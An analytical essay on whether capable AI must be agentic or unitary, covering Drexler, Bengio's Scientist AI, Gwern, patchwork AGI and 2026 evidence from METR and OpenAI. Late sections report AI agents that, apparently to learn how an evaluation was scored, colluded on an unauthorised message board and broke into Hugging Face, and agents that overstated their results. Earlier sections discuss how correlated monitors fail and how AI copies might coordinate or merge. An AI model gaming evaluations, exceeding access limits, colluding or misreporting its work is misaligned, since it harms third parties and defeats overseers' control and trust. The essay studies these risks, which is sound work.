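In *AI 2027*, a very capable system develops its own goals, and its many copies act as one. Both ideas are much older than the scenario, and theorists have argued for and against each. Their arguments often don't distinguish what engineers could build from what they will build. A single workable design would show that highly capable AI without agency is possible, but it would be weak evidence that most capable AI will lack agency, because that also depends on what the design costs, who wants it and what competitors do.

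### Intelligence as a resource

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that AI can be capable without being an agent. He starts from how people make and use AI systems. Research and development produces the systems, which perform tasks, or in his terms provide services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it, speeding up progress without any one program rewriting itself.

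Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a stock of systems that covers nearly every task, including developing new systems as needed. If a hospital wants to read a new kind of scan, one service gathers the data, another trains a model and another tests it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, the slides for a January 2019 talk, Drexler equates this automated development of services with general intelligence. No general-purpose agent has to exist. Someone could build one, but he thinks it would offer no compelling value because the services could already do the same work.

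The slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it combines a forecast with a recommendation. A reader can agree that services would be safer and still doubt that developers will stop at services.

In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he substantially revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that many people expect a powerful AI to have goals and defend itself because they are generalising from animals. Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything an animal's brain does. AI training, by contrast, adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on tasks, and researchers keep the architectures and training methods that work. Neither process targets the model's own survival.

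Drexler expects AI systems to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role and have no projects of their own. They can do without some features that animals need. For example, a fleet of vehicles can pool its experience and share the resulting updates, so knowledge persists even if no individual vehicle does. Drexler argues in a shorter essay, *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, that learning and acting can also be separate. A child may learn quickly but have few skills, while an adult with a certain kind of amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing new. Developers can train a model on filtered data and test it before putting it to use.

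In a well-known argument for why AI could be dangerous, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it succeed. Drexler accepts the argument but stresses that it applies only if the system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. It also depends on the scope of the goal. A system whose whole aim is to translate one contract by noon, within a fixed computing budget, has little reason to gather more resources.

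Drexler concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, and that they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it. He also accepts that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, can produce goal-directed behaviour. He calls such behaviour "contingent agency" and thinks developers can correct it more easily than they could a drive that everything else depended on. He also expects a different kind of serious harm from systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want.

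The evolutionary argument removes one reason to expect self-preservation but leaves another. A model that someone switches off partway through a week-long task doesn't finish it, so training on long tasks could reward whatever keeps the work going, even though nobody included survival in the objective. Drexler's comparison of AI development to breeding domestic animals is apt, but it also gives some support to the opposing view, because breeding sheepdogs to be useful to people still produced animals that pursue sheep with great determination.

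Part of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports a 2026 Nature commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objected in a comment under the post that, on a plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. An oracle could have general capability if that means doing a wide range of cognitive tasks. But people also run projects for six months, which an oracle can't do without someone to act on its answers.

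### Splitting agency into parts

If agency has components, engineers might supply some and leave out others. The Alignment Forum essay on decomposing agency lists four: goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. People already divide these among themselves. A management consultant plans for a client but doesn't set the client's goals. A doctor treating a patient in a coma provides everything except the goals, which are the patient's. The essay does not strongly claim that such divisions would be easy or efficient in AI, and it says that it might be hard to produce strong planning ability without also producing some goals.

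*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three pillars. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal.

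Goal-directedness is the least obvious of these, and Bengio and colleagues argue that small details of training can produce it. A program that sorts photographs has no goal in their sense if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities. If its developers give one category twice the weight of another, it has a preference. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goal either, but it becomes goal-directed when a company trains it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly.

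Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three pillars to escape human control in the ways they fear: broad intelligence, affordances (the ability to act) and goals. They conclude that removing any one would prevent most of those outcomes. A narrow system such as a self-driving car lacks broad intelligence. A system that cannot act lacks affordances, although they warn that talking to its operators already gives an AI some. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and allows very few actions.

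### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, in the form of statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. It doesn't choose one theory and rely on it. With D for the data and T for a theory, it calculates:

P(Y | X, D) = sum over all T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

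The machine averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. A theory's prior weight falls exponentially with its length, so a long theory has to fit the data much better than a short one to get the same weight in the average.

The averaging matters for safety because a single theory can miss a risk. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the data equally well, but one puts the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm at 30% and the other puts it at zero. The average is 15%, which is high enough to block the action under any cautious rule. An ordinary training method might settle on the second theory alone and give a risk estimate of zero. Bengio and colleagues want to use the system this way, as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose.

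The design keeps goals out of the system because each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the prior. A perfectly trained system therefore can't select an answer for its effects. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a problem, because a published prediction about an election can change the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for the probability in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

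It is uncertain how well this would work with real neural networks. A trained network only approximates the correct probabilities, and the methods that Bengio and colleagues would build on have so far handled only short theories in particular domains. Their more modest near-term plan is to make a guardrail by further training an existing model. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the next step, a mathematical framework from a team led by Bengio for the safety of a predictor with no goals of its own. The framework would cover only systems that meet its assumptions, and engineers would still have to show that a trained model meets them. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, is more pessimistic. Its author expects the method to fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and thinks that even a successful version would run into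 the same alignment failures as agents.

Bengio and colleagues themselves describe the most important limit. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and repeat this in a loop. The predictor still has no goals, but together with the loop it forms an agent. The loop is a short program, whereas the predictor may have cost billions to train. Anyone who gets unrestricted access to a highly capable predictor therefore needs to add little to build a highly capable agent. Bengio and colleagues answer that the guardrail should screen such questions, and that security and law must provide the remaining protection.

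### Why tools might lose to agents

The opposing case grew out of an exchange about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term around 2011, used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the decision to the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave the acting to people, so AGI should look like a tool by default.

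Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents will beat tools twice over, on economics and on intelligence. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, puts the economic argument in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about bottlenecks. If people account for a share h of the original time and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

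1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

However large s becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/h. As the AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of human review. If AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of which are review. Dropping the review would then make the job another twelve times faster, while at the start it would have saved only a tenth of the time.

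Human involvement may also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Most customers also want a result, such as reaching their destination, rather than advice, such as directions.

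Gwern's less familiar argument is that agents can be more intelligent because a learner that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand trials, but ten are enough if each test halves the remaining range. In general, choosing the examples can cut the number needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a simple proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. The agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool.

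The proof is sound, but it compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. It leaves out the cost of training them, the damage an agent does while it learns, and the value of being able to predict its behaviour. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network choosing which part of an image to examine and a program choosing which temperature to test. Neither choice requires plans about the outside world. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system can design good experiments from probabilities alone, with no agent trained by reinforcement. If they are right, a system can gain much of the learning advantage without the kind of agency that worries people. Agents would still have an advantage in work such as robotics, where random movements almost never succeed and a learner makes progress only by building on its own attempts.

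The economic pressure to build agents is harder to dismiss, and Bengio and colleagues agree with Gwern about it. They write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic and autonomous systems. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives the same commercial explanation and adds that training for effectiveness itself tends to make systems more driven, whatever their developers want.

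Long tasks strengthen the case. Suppose a task has 20 points at which the next step depends on what has just happened. Even with only two outcomes at each point, complete instructions would have to cover about a million sequences. Nobody will write that many, so a person or the AI has to revise the plan along the way. A person who does this becomes the bottleneck. If the AI does it, the AI is making and carrying out a multi-step plan in pursuit of a goal, which is what agency means. A system that completes long tasks unaided is therefore an agent by definition. This doesn't settle whether the system has any goal that outlasts the task, and Drexler's reply depends on that question.

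In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler proposes that capable AI should work the way large organisations do. Some systems draft competing plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and further systems carry out parts of the chosen plan with limited authority and resources. Each system may be an agent within its task, but none has the whole project as its goal. Amdahl's law suggests that this arrangement is more likely to last where human decisions take up little of the total time. If they take 1% of the time needed to plan and build a railway, AI can speed up the project by at most a factor of 100, and few builders would give up control to exceed that. If a human check takes half the time of a financial trade, the limit is a factor of two, and a firm that keeps the check will lose to one that doesn't. Drexler's claim that competition gives little incentive to hand over strategic decisions is therefore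 convincing for slow, consequential choices but much less so for fast, repeated ones.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, argues that a planning tool may also recommend putting itself in charge. A tool that looks for the best plan must consider every resource its user controls, and one of the most powerful is the tool itself. It could recommend taking charge without any desire for power. The user can refuse, but might not do so under pressure.

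### What engineers could build and what they will build

Drexler and Bengio have the stronger argument about what is possible. Nobody has shown that a system must have goals to predict, explain or design well. Language models offer some historical support, since they became good at planning and forecasting while they were still not particularly agentic. *LLMs as a planning overhang* contrasts this sequence with older expectations. But it also means that anyone who adds agency to these models starts with a capable planner.

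Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls on his opponents, because they must show that dangerous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only one kind of capable system that stays under control. This is correct as a reply to anyone who says that capability must bring agency. In a forecast of risk, however, the burden falls on those who expect no trouble, because they must assume that no developer will build even one dangerous agent.

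Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers could each build a highly capable agent, and each has an 80% chance of choosing not to. On average, eight refrain, so "most developers will build tools" is a good forecast. But if they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is only 11%. If one law or treaty binds all of them, so that they refrain together or not at all, that chance is 80%. A forecast that all ten will refrain therefore depends heavily on whether anything ties their decisions together.

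The prediction that tools will prevail can also bundle assumptions. One defender of tool AI, in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?*, admitted to making "a fairly conjunctive argument". The more exactly he defined a tool, the less confident he could be that almost all powerful AI would be one.

Capability and agency would be inseparable if systems that learn only to predict stopped improving at some level and only training on long sequences of actions took them further. The same would be true if a predictor trained only for accuracy developed hidden goals as it grew. The first possibility would be less likely if a predictor never trained on the results of its actions matched the best agents at scientific explanation and experimental design for a similar cost. Researchers can look for hidden goals by checking a predictor's errors. Errors that consistently push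 events in one direction would suggest hidden goals, while random errors would suggest that it has none. Forecasting what developers will choose to build requires different evidence, above all whether customers keep human approval steps once agents that don't need them are reliable, cheap and legal.

### Why one system might come to dominate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world in which a single decision-making agency has final control. Examples would be a world government, a global dictatorship or an AI without rivals. A singleton is different from a unitary system, although the two are easy to confuse. A singleton may consist of many separate governments or machines under one binding agreement, and an AI with one set of goals may have a dozen equals and control very little.

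Bostrom warned that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control of the world. A scenario without an AI agent can therefore still end with power concentrated in one person.

The usual argument for a dominant AI starts with one project's lead over the others. As with OpenBrain, a head start is worth more the faster research moves, but speed alone doesn't widen the relative gap. Suppose capability doubles every month and two projects are six months apart on the same path. The leader is always 64 times as capable as its rival. It pulls further ahead only if doublings get shorter or if it can hold the other project back. The argument also needs the lead to last, and Drexler gives a reason to doubt that it would. When one AI team finds a better architecture, others can adopt it from a publication or an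 open release, whereas birds can't pass their wings on to other lineages. This reply is weaker if developers keep their best methods secret, which a leading developer has strong reason to do.

Autonomy matters to the argument because a fully autonomous AI could run its whole operation with copies of itself, while a human dictator depends on soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or defect. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI might see its goals, rather than any particular running program, as the self it should preserve. It would then have reason to make copies that share those goals, and millions of copies could exchange information far faster than people can talk.

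Copies of the same model can still have conflicting goals. If two construction firms use the same model to bid for the same contract, each copy tries to win it for its own client, so the copies compete. Copies cooperate if their goals refer to the state of the world, such as a cure for malaria, but they may compete if their goals refer to "my client" or "my task". Writers who infer a single actor from a single model usually assume goals of the first kind.

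Rivals might also merge. Suppose two equally powerful AI systems want different things, and a fight would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. With even odds, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. If they instead replace themselves with one successor that divides its effort equally between their goals, each gets 50%. People can seldom make such bargains, because they can't reliably inspect a rival's intentions or bind a successor. AI systems might be able to do both if they could read and verify each other's code, but that would be hard, since a large neural network's code reveals very little about its goals. And if two systems could verify each other that well, a treaty would serve them as well as a merger, leaving two separate systems that act as one towards everybody else.

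### Services, patchworks and the case for many systems

Drexler's services model is an alternative to a single dominant AI. He argues that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising one goal, even if every part is rational. A familiar voting puzzle shows how. Three programs rank the options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each program's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the group can't be described as maximising a single goal.

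Tomašev and colleagues build on Drexler in their December 2025 paper on patchwork AGI. They argue that economics favours many systems because the best general model costs too much for most jobs. Businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and developers respond with specialised ones. Progress then consists of getting better at directing each task to the right system. General intelligence becomes, in their phrase, a "state of affairs", somewhat as a city can feed itself although no resident knows how.

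Such a patchwork might emerge unnoticed, because no laboratory would have a single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, across enough fields to count as general. Growth could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a program that is much better at dividing up work. Growth also depends on how easily agents can find and hire each other. Common communication standards make this easier, while difficult integration with existing businesses keeps the network sparse.

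Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that specialists need less data than a single model. They assume that the world's tasks fall into K separate types. A single model that ignores this structure has to learn in a space with D dimensions, and the data it needs grows as (1/ε)^D for an error of ε. Specialists each learn a simpler task with at most d dimensions, and together need data that grows as K^d × (1/ε)^d. If D is 10, d is 2, K is 5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give ten billion for the single model and 2,500 for the specialists, leaving out constants.

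Nearly all of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Liao and colleagues do not account for the single model's ability to discover that the tasks are separate, although large neural networks do learn such structure, and in their main comparison they assume that each task reaches the right specialist. When they include the errors of the program that assigns tasks, the total error falls as specialists are added, up to a point, and then rises. They also report that real multi-agent systems often fail through poor design, conflicting behaviour and weak checking, which they blame on badly arranged connections between agents.

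Even a flawless argument for division of labour in AI would not show that the future holds many separate actors, because specialised parts can share a single set of goals. Some current models, as Liao and colleagues discuss, already contain specialised sub-networks and send each input to a few of them, yet such a model is normally counted as one AI. Liao and colleagues define "agentic AI" by collaboration among several agents, which obscures the difference between specialised parts and separate actors. The definition also bundles agency with plurality, whereas most scenarios bundle it with a single system.

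### How many systems can act as one

A group of limited agents could come to behave like a single powerful one in several ways. The simplest is for one program to set the objectives and assign all the work, which makes the others its tools, however many there are. The agents may also share an origin. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents copied from one base model are less likely to conflict with each other, which makes the group more efficient. This also removes a protection, because the agents are less likely to stop each other.

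Agents can coordinate without a leader or any messages between them. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. They warn that agents could settle on harmful strategies in the same way. Drexler, however, considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. Both could be right, because his claim concerns question-answering systems whose designers set out to prevent collusion, while the pricing algorithms competed in a simulated market without such safeguards.

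An organisation can also have aims that none of its members has. A company may pursue a merger that most of its staff oppose, because its rules turn many separate decisions into one policy. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea of a "group agent" to AI. A collective of AI agents could hold something like beliefs and goals that none of its members has, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal them. The voting circle shows only that a group of agents can lack a single goal. Groups with a hierarchy or a common budget often have one.

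Having many systems therefore doesn't ensure safety by itself. The benefit depends mostly on whether they fail independently. Suppose five AI monitors check an agent's work and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 100,000 gets past all five. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they all share, as might happen with five copies of one model, at least 5% get past all five, and adding more copies can't lower the rate below that.

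Having many agents instead of a single system has one advantage, which is that messages and payments between agents are easier to observe than the inner workings of a large network. Tomašev and colleagues propose limits on what each agent may access, records that nobody can alter, and automatic halts when activity spikes. They think a market of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. They also warn that careful agents may lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and computing power, and that the volume of transactions may overwhelm the people who are supposed to approve them.

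Autonomous AI would almost have to end up as a single system if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became overwhelming, if methods stayed secret, and if copies of a model kept the same goals whoever they worked for. Evidence against a single system would include competitors catching up within months even while AI does much of the research, and copies of one model bargaining hard against each other for different clients. Copies quietly cooperating at their clients' expense would be evidence for it.

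Experimenters could test whether a patchwork of AI agents acts as a single agent by replacing some of its members, changing the instructions of others and removing the coordinator. If the group reorganises and keeps working towards the same end, its goal doesn't depend on any one member, and people should treat it as a single agent. It was a set of services if it stops working or its members start pursuing different ends.

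## What AI systems in use show about capability, autonomy and coordination

Drexler expects capable AI to act only when someone gives it a task, while Gwern expects customers and competition to favour agents that act on their own. By late 2026, each could cite real systems as evidence. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results in research mathematics from a model that had mostly received one prompt per problem. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together, without permission, to break into another company's systems.

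### Research mathematics from a single prompt

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), summarising the company's announcement, says each group either settles an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The model therefore solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems. Mathematicians had left these problems unsolved, so 9% is a better result than it would be for routine calculations.

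*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI supplied the problems and decided what to publish. Proving a theorem doesn't require a model to choose its own goals, spend money, deal with people or carry a project over from one problem to the next.

But a short prompt can start a lot of work. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on each answer. If the model received only one prompt, nobody approved its steps along the way, so it was autonomous in the strict sense. It probably had some agency too, since a long proof usually requires making a plan and revising it after failed attempts. Both properties were limited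 to one problem and ended with the answer, which is close to what Drexler means by responsive agency. The release supports his claim that AI can do very difficult intellectual work without having projects of its own. It gives less support to the goalless predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, because it doesn't show that a model trained only to predict could find the same proofs.

Mathematics also suits this arrangement unusually well. Gwern argued for agents on the grounds that human review becomes the bottleneck as AI gets faster. If a specialist needed a week to check each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take almost 14 years. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Checking proofs this way removes much of the delay without giving the model any more freedom. Few other kinds of work can be checked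 mechanically; no program can confirm, for example, that a hospital's new staffing plan is a good idea.

People did more of the work in a smaller release in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. At OpenAI's developer prices for its Sol model, the computing used to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 for each advance. Paying people to prepare the manuscripts may well have cost more than finding the proofs, and Gwern expects a company to remove people from the process in that situation.

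### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known evidence of growing autonomy is METR's time horizon, which *AI 2027* used to date its superhuman coder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives more than a hundred such tasks to an AI agent, six times each. The agent has tools and works through many steps by itself, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can produce. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. Such a curve can be written as:

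P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models, nearly five doublings in 20 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

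A 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

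Success half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. It may be enough for a programmer who can test the result in a minute, but not for a bank that lets an agent change its payment system. If b = 1 in the formula, a value chosen only for illustration, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

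METR looked at how an agent running GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running the agent repeatedly helps only with that last third.

The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the work that an agent could do alone, not how much autonomy anyone gives it. A company can require approval for every change made by an agent with a 27-hour horizon. A longer horizon makes that rule more burdensome, because it interrupts work that the agent might have finished without help. This indirectly supports Gwern's prediction that people will drop approval steps, but it doesn't show that they have.

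### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. The people who set the times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours. An experienced member of the team might need much less. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

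*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the times people took to complete the tasks, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Differences in skill could still affect the doubling time. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional.

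*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a bigger discrepancy. It compares OpenAI and Google data on how long a task AI can complete with 80% success in the companies' own work with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a general capability index. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, but errors in the human task times alone are unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

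At one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that agents reach any given level on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. That delay would matter much more to a forecast for 2027 than to one for 2040. However, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A scenario's record therefore depends heavily on the measure used, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded coding horizons on METR's tasks.

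### Research skills that developed unevenly

General capability requires breadth, and AI research is a good test of it because it combines programming, invention and judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the harder tasks. Models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

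The usual explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding success, which is easy in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this account. It found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no comparable change on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change on that test.

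But AI systems also fail at some tasks where success is easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models being tested could run experiments and compare the results, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models already knew of the method, which made the test easier. They did better but still did not fully solve it.

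The agents had a numerical score to improve, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. Part of it may be that testing a bad idea for a training method uses up an experiment, whereas a wrong step in a proof wastes only some text. The agents also overstated their results in their reports, so a manager who read only those would have thought the project was going much better than it was. This limits how far anyone could leave the agents unsupervised.

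*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) separates building an experiment from doing good research with it. Agents given two research questions from unpublished work did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Routine office work shows a similar gap between test scores and acceptable results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on its general capability index.

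The contrast between these failures and the 372 results in mathematics may come partly from how the researchers counted. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish whatever worked, while Owen and Bye named one invention in advance, and Kirgis and colleagues named two questions. If an agent had an independent 9% chance of solving each of these three problems, the same as the model's success rate in mathematics, it would fail at all three about 75% of the time. Three failures are therefore weak evidence that AI is worse at machine learning research than at mathematics.

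These results are better evidence about what people can delegate. A 9% success rate is very useful to someone who wants new theorems, has thousands of problems to choose from and can easily recognise a correct proof, but nearly useless to someone who needs one particular method by the end of the month. This matters for the automated research in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has to solve particular problems in sequence. AI could still speed up research a good deal by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and reject the bad answers. That would be consistent with the acceleration that led forecasters to shorten their timelines in November.

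### Separate agents in a common effort

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack that lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

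The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, which METR considers a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers. This aim is much narrower than Agent-4's pursuit of influence in *AI 2027*, and one might expect it from systems whose training rewards high scores. If that training produced the behaviour, the incident is an example of Drexler's contingent agency, since the behaviour did not come from a general drive to survive. But an agent with such a narrow aim can still attack a company that has nothing to do with the evaluation.

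The agents' motives are uncertain because the investigators had to infer them from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what affects its behaviour. The seven hundred agents may also have joined for different reasons.

The group counts as a unitary system only if its agents shared one set of goals, and they could have cooperated without doing so. Students who pass notes during an exam cooperate closely, but each wants a good mark for themselves. The agents may likewise have had separate aims that required the same information. About 500 of them used the message board but did not join the attack, which suggests that the group was less unified than the 300,000 copies of Agent-4, though a division of labour could also explain why they stayed out. Evidence that agents gave up points on their own tests to help the others, or kept working on the attack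 after it stopped being useful to them, would support the idea of a single set of goals.

The incident only partly matches the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues described, because it was a single event in one field.

The break-in also complicates the claim that autonomy is a design decision. In the July evaluation, OpenAI set a limit and hundreds of agents went past it. A system can therefore act with more autonomy than its developer allows, so a scenario that assumes developers will keep AI under tight control has to argue both that they will set strict limits and that the systems will stay within them.

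Tests of single agents can't detect coordination between agents. METR's time horizon comes from independent runs, each with one agent working on one task, so it doesn't measure what 700 agents can do together. If agents in separate runs share what they learn, the runs are no longer independent, and a developer who tests 1,200 agents may overestimate how many independent results it has.

### Extending these observations to more capable AI

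The mathematics release shows that an AI can have research-level ability without having projects of its own, and the break-in shows that agents which developers run separately do not always stay separate. Neither case establishes how likely features are to separate or combine in future systems, because that depends on how often each outcome occurs and how the rate changes as models improve.

OpenAI published the number of attempts as well as successes in mathematics, so anyone can calculate a success rate. To calculate a rate of unauthorised cooperation, we would need to count similar evaluations in which the agents could have cooperated but didn't. If 1,000 independent evaluations passed without an incident, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, but only for those models under those conditions. The rate could differ for a more capable model, which might be better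 at finding and persuading other agents, but also better at understanding that its developer doesn't want it to.

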